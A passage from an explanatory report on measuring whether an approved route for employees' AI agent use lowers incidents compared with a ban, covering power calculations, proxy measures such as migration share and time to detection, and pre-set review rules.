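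For 80% power at the 5% level, the expected difference has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard deviations. If λ is the expected number of incidents under the ban and the two periods are equally long, then

√λ − √(λ/2) = 2.80 × 0.71

0.293√λ = 1.98

λ ≈ 46

At 0.5 incidents a week, it takes about 92 weeks to reach 46 incidents. The company would need another 92 weeks with agents permitted, so the whole comparison would take about three and a half years. Splitting the company in half and running both policies at once wouldn't be faster, because each half would have only half the incidents.

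The approximation is fairly accurate. An exact test, which doesn't use square roots, would have about 75% power with 46 expected incidents and would need a little over 50 to reach 80%. The Kenyan trial provides another check, since Agweyu and colleagues also planned to detect a halving with 80% power. Their target of 9,000 patients, less 10% for dropouts, implies about 81 treatment failures in the control group. They had increased the sample by half because they assumed that patients of the same clinician would have similar outcomes. Without that increase, the expected number of failures is about 54.

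Smaller effects take far longer to detect:

| True reduction in incidents | Expected incidents needed under the ban | Weeks needed under each policy |
|---|---|---|
| 56% (permission with no new use) | 35 | 69 |
| 50% | 46 | 92 |
| 25% | 219 | 437 |
| 16% (permission with 2,000 new runs) | 563 | 1,126 |

These figures are optimistic. Incidents often cluster, as when one bad setting causes five in the same team. *A platform trial design for preventive vaccines against Marburg virus* gives an example in which 600 clustered events provide only as much information as 150 independent ones. Unrelated losses also add noise. If the company can't tell agent incidents from human mistakes, and human mistakes cause two incidents a week, it would need more than 11 years under each policy to detect that agent incidents had halved.

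Twenty similar companies that pooled their counts could in theory reach 46 incidents under the ban in about five weeks. An insurer or industry group could organize this, although the companies would all have to use the same definition of an incident.

### Earlier measures

Most organizations can't wait three years, so they need measures that change sooner.

| Measure | What it can show | What it can't show |
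|---|---|---|
| Migration share | Whether the route reaches the use it is supposed to replace | Whether the route is safer |
| Remaining hidden use | Whether people still run agents outside the route | Whether a fall means they stopped or hid better |
| Near misses per 1,000 approved runs | Which mistakes the safeguards catch | How the route compares with the ban, since hidden near misses leave no record |
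| Time to detection | How long damage can spread before someone acts | Anything about incidents nobody found |
| Time to approval | Whether delay is likely to drive people away | Whether reviewers made good decisions |

Migration share is the easiest to get wrong, because some people who join the route are new users and others keep their hidden agents. The registration form could ask what people used before and how often, and the company could compare the answers with an estimate of hidden use from before the route opened. It should measure hidden use again afterward with the same survey or scan, because a more sensitive scan could make hidden use appear to grow.

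More reported near misses could mean that agents are getting worse or that employees trust the reporting system more. Blocked actions are easier to interpret than voluntary reports, as long as the blocking rules stay the same.

Staged incidents give a better estimate of time to detection than real ones, because the company knows when each began and can count those that nobody noticed. Employees may be good at detecting incidents. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, ran a 15-month experiment with more than 14,000 employees of one company and found that staff reports allowed fast detection of new phishing campaigns. But people can recognize a suspicious email more easily than a colleague's agent copying files.

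For time to approval, the company should include requests that are still waiting. Otherwise, the average looks best when reviewers ignore the difficult ones.

None of these measures can replace a count of incidents. In Kenya, clinicians with AI advice were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan, yet treatment failures didn't fall significantly. Even with 196 failures in total, the result was consistent with anything from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher.

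### Rules for tightening, extending or closing the route

The company should decide how it will respond to each possible result before it sees the data, because managers who like the route can easily explain away a bad quarter. In the Kenyan trial, an independent safety board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending the trial.

Suppose the invented company expects 700 runs a week to move to the route and 2,000 new ones to join them. At 0.1 incidents per 1,000 runs, it should expect about 3.5 approved incidents every 13 weeks. It could adopt these rules, with the strictest one deciding if several apply:

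| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| At most 5 approved incidents in 13 weeks, and fewer than three new runs for each run that moved | Extend the route to more teams |
| 6 or 7 approved incidents, or three to four new runs for each run that moved | Keep the route as it is and admit no more teams |
| More than four new runs for each run that moved | Tighten the route by limiting scheduled runs |
| 8 or more approved incidents | Allow only read-only use until someone outside the team finds the cause, and close the route if the next review also finds 8 or more |
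| Any leak of customer records | Suspend that use the same day, without waiting for a review |

The limit of four new runs is the break-even point. The limit of eight incidents comes from the Poisson distribution. If the route works as planned, there is about a 3% chance of eight or more incidents in 13 weeks. If it is no safer than hidden use, the company should expect about 18 incidents, and the chance of eight or more is over 99%. The company can therefore detect a route that has gone badly wrong much sooner than it can detect a halving of incidents.

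The rule is less likely to catch moderate problems. If approved runs cause twice as many incidents as planned, permission is already worse than the ban, but a review has only about a 40% chance of finding eight or more incidents. The company should keep a running total of incidents across reviews, especially since the rate may gradually rise.

Frequent reviews also cause false alarms. With four reviews a year, a route that works as planned has about a 10% chance of reaching eight incidents in at least one review. That risk is tolerable when the first response is a temporary restriction, but is a good reason not to close the route after a single bad review.

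Closing the approved route may return the 700 runs that moved there to secret use, where they would cause about 4.6 incidents every 13 weeks. If a quarter of the new runs also continued in secret, the total would be almost eight, about the same number that led the company to close the route. The company should therefore have a way to block hidden agents before it closes the route.
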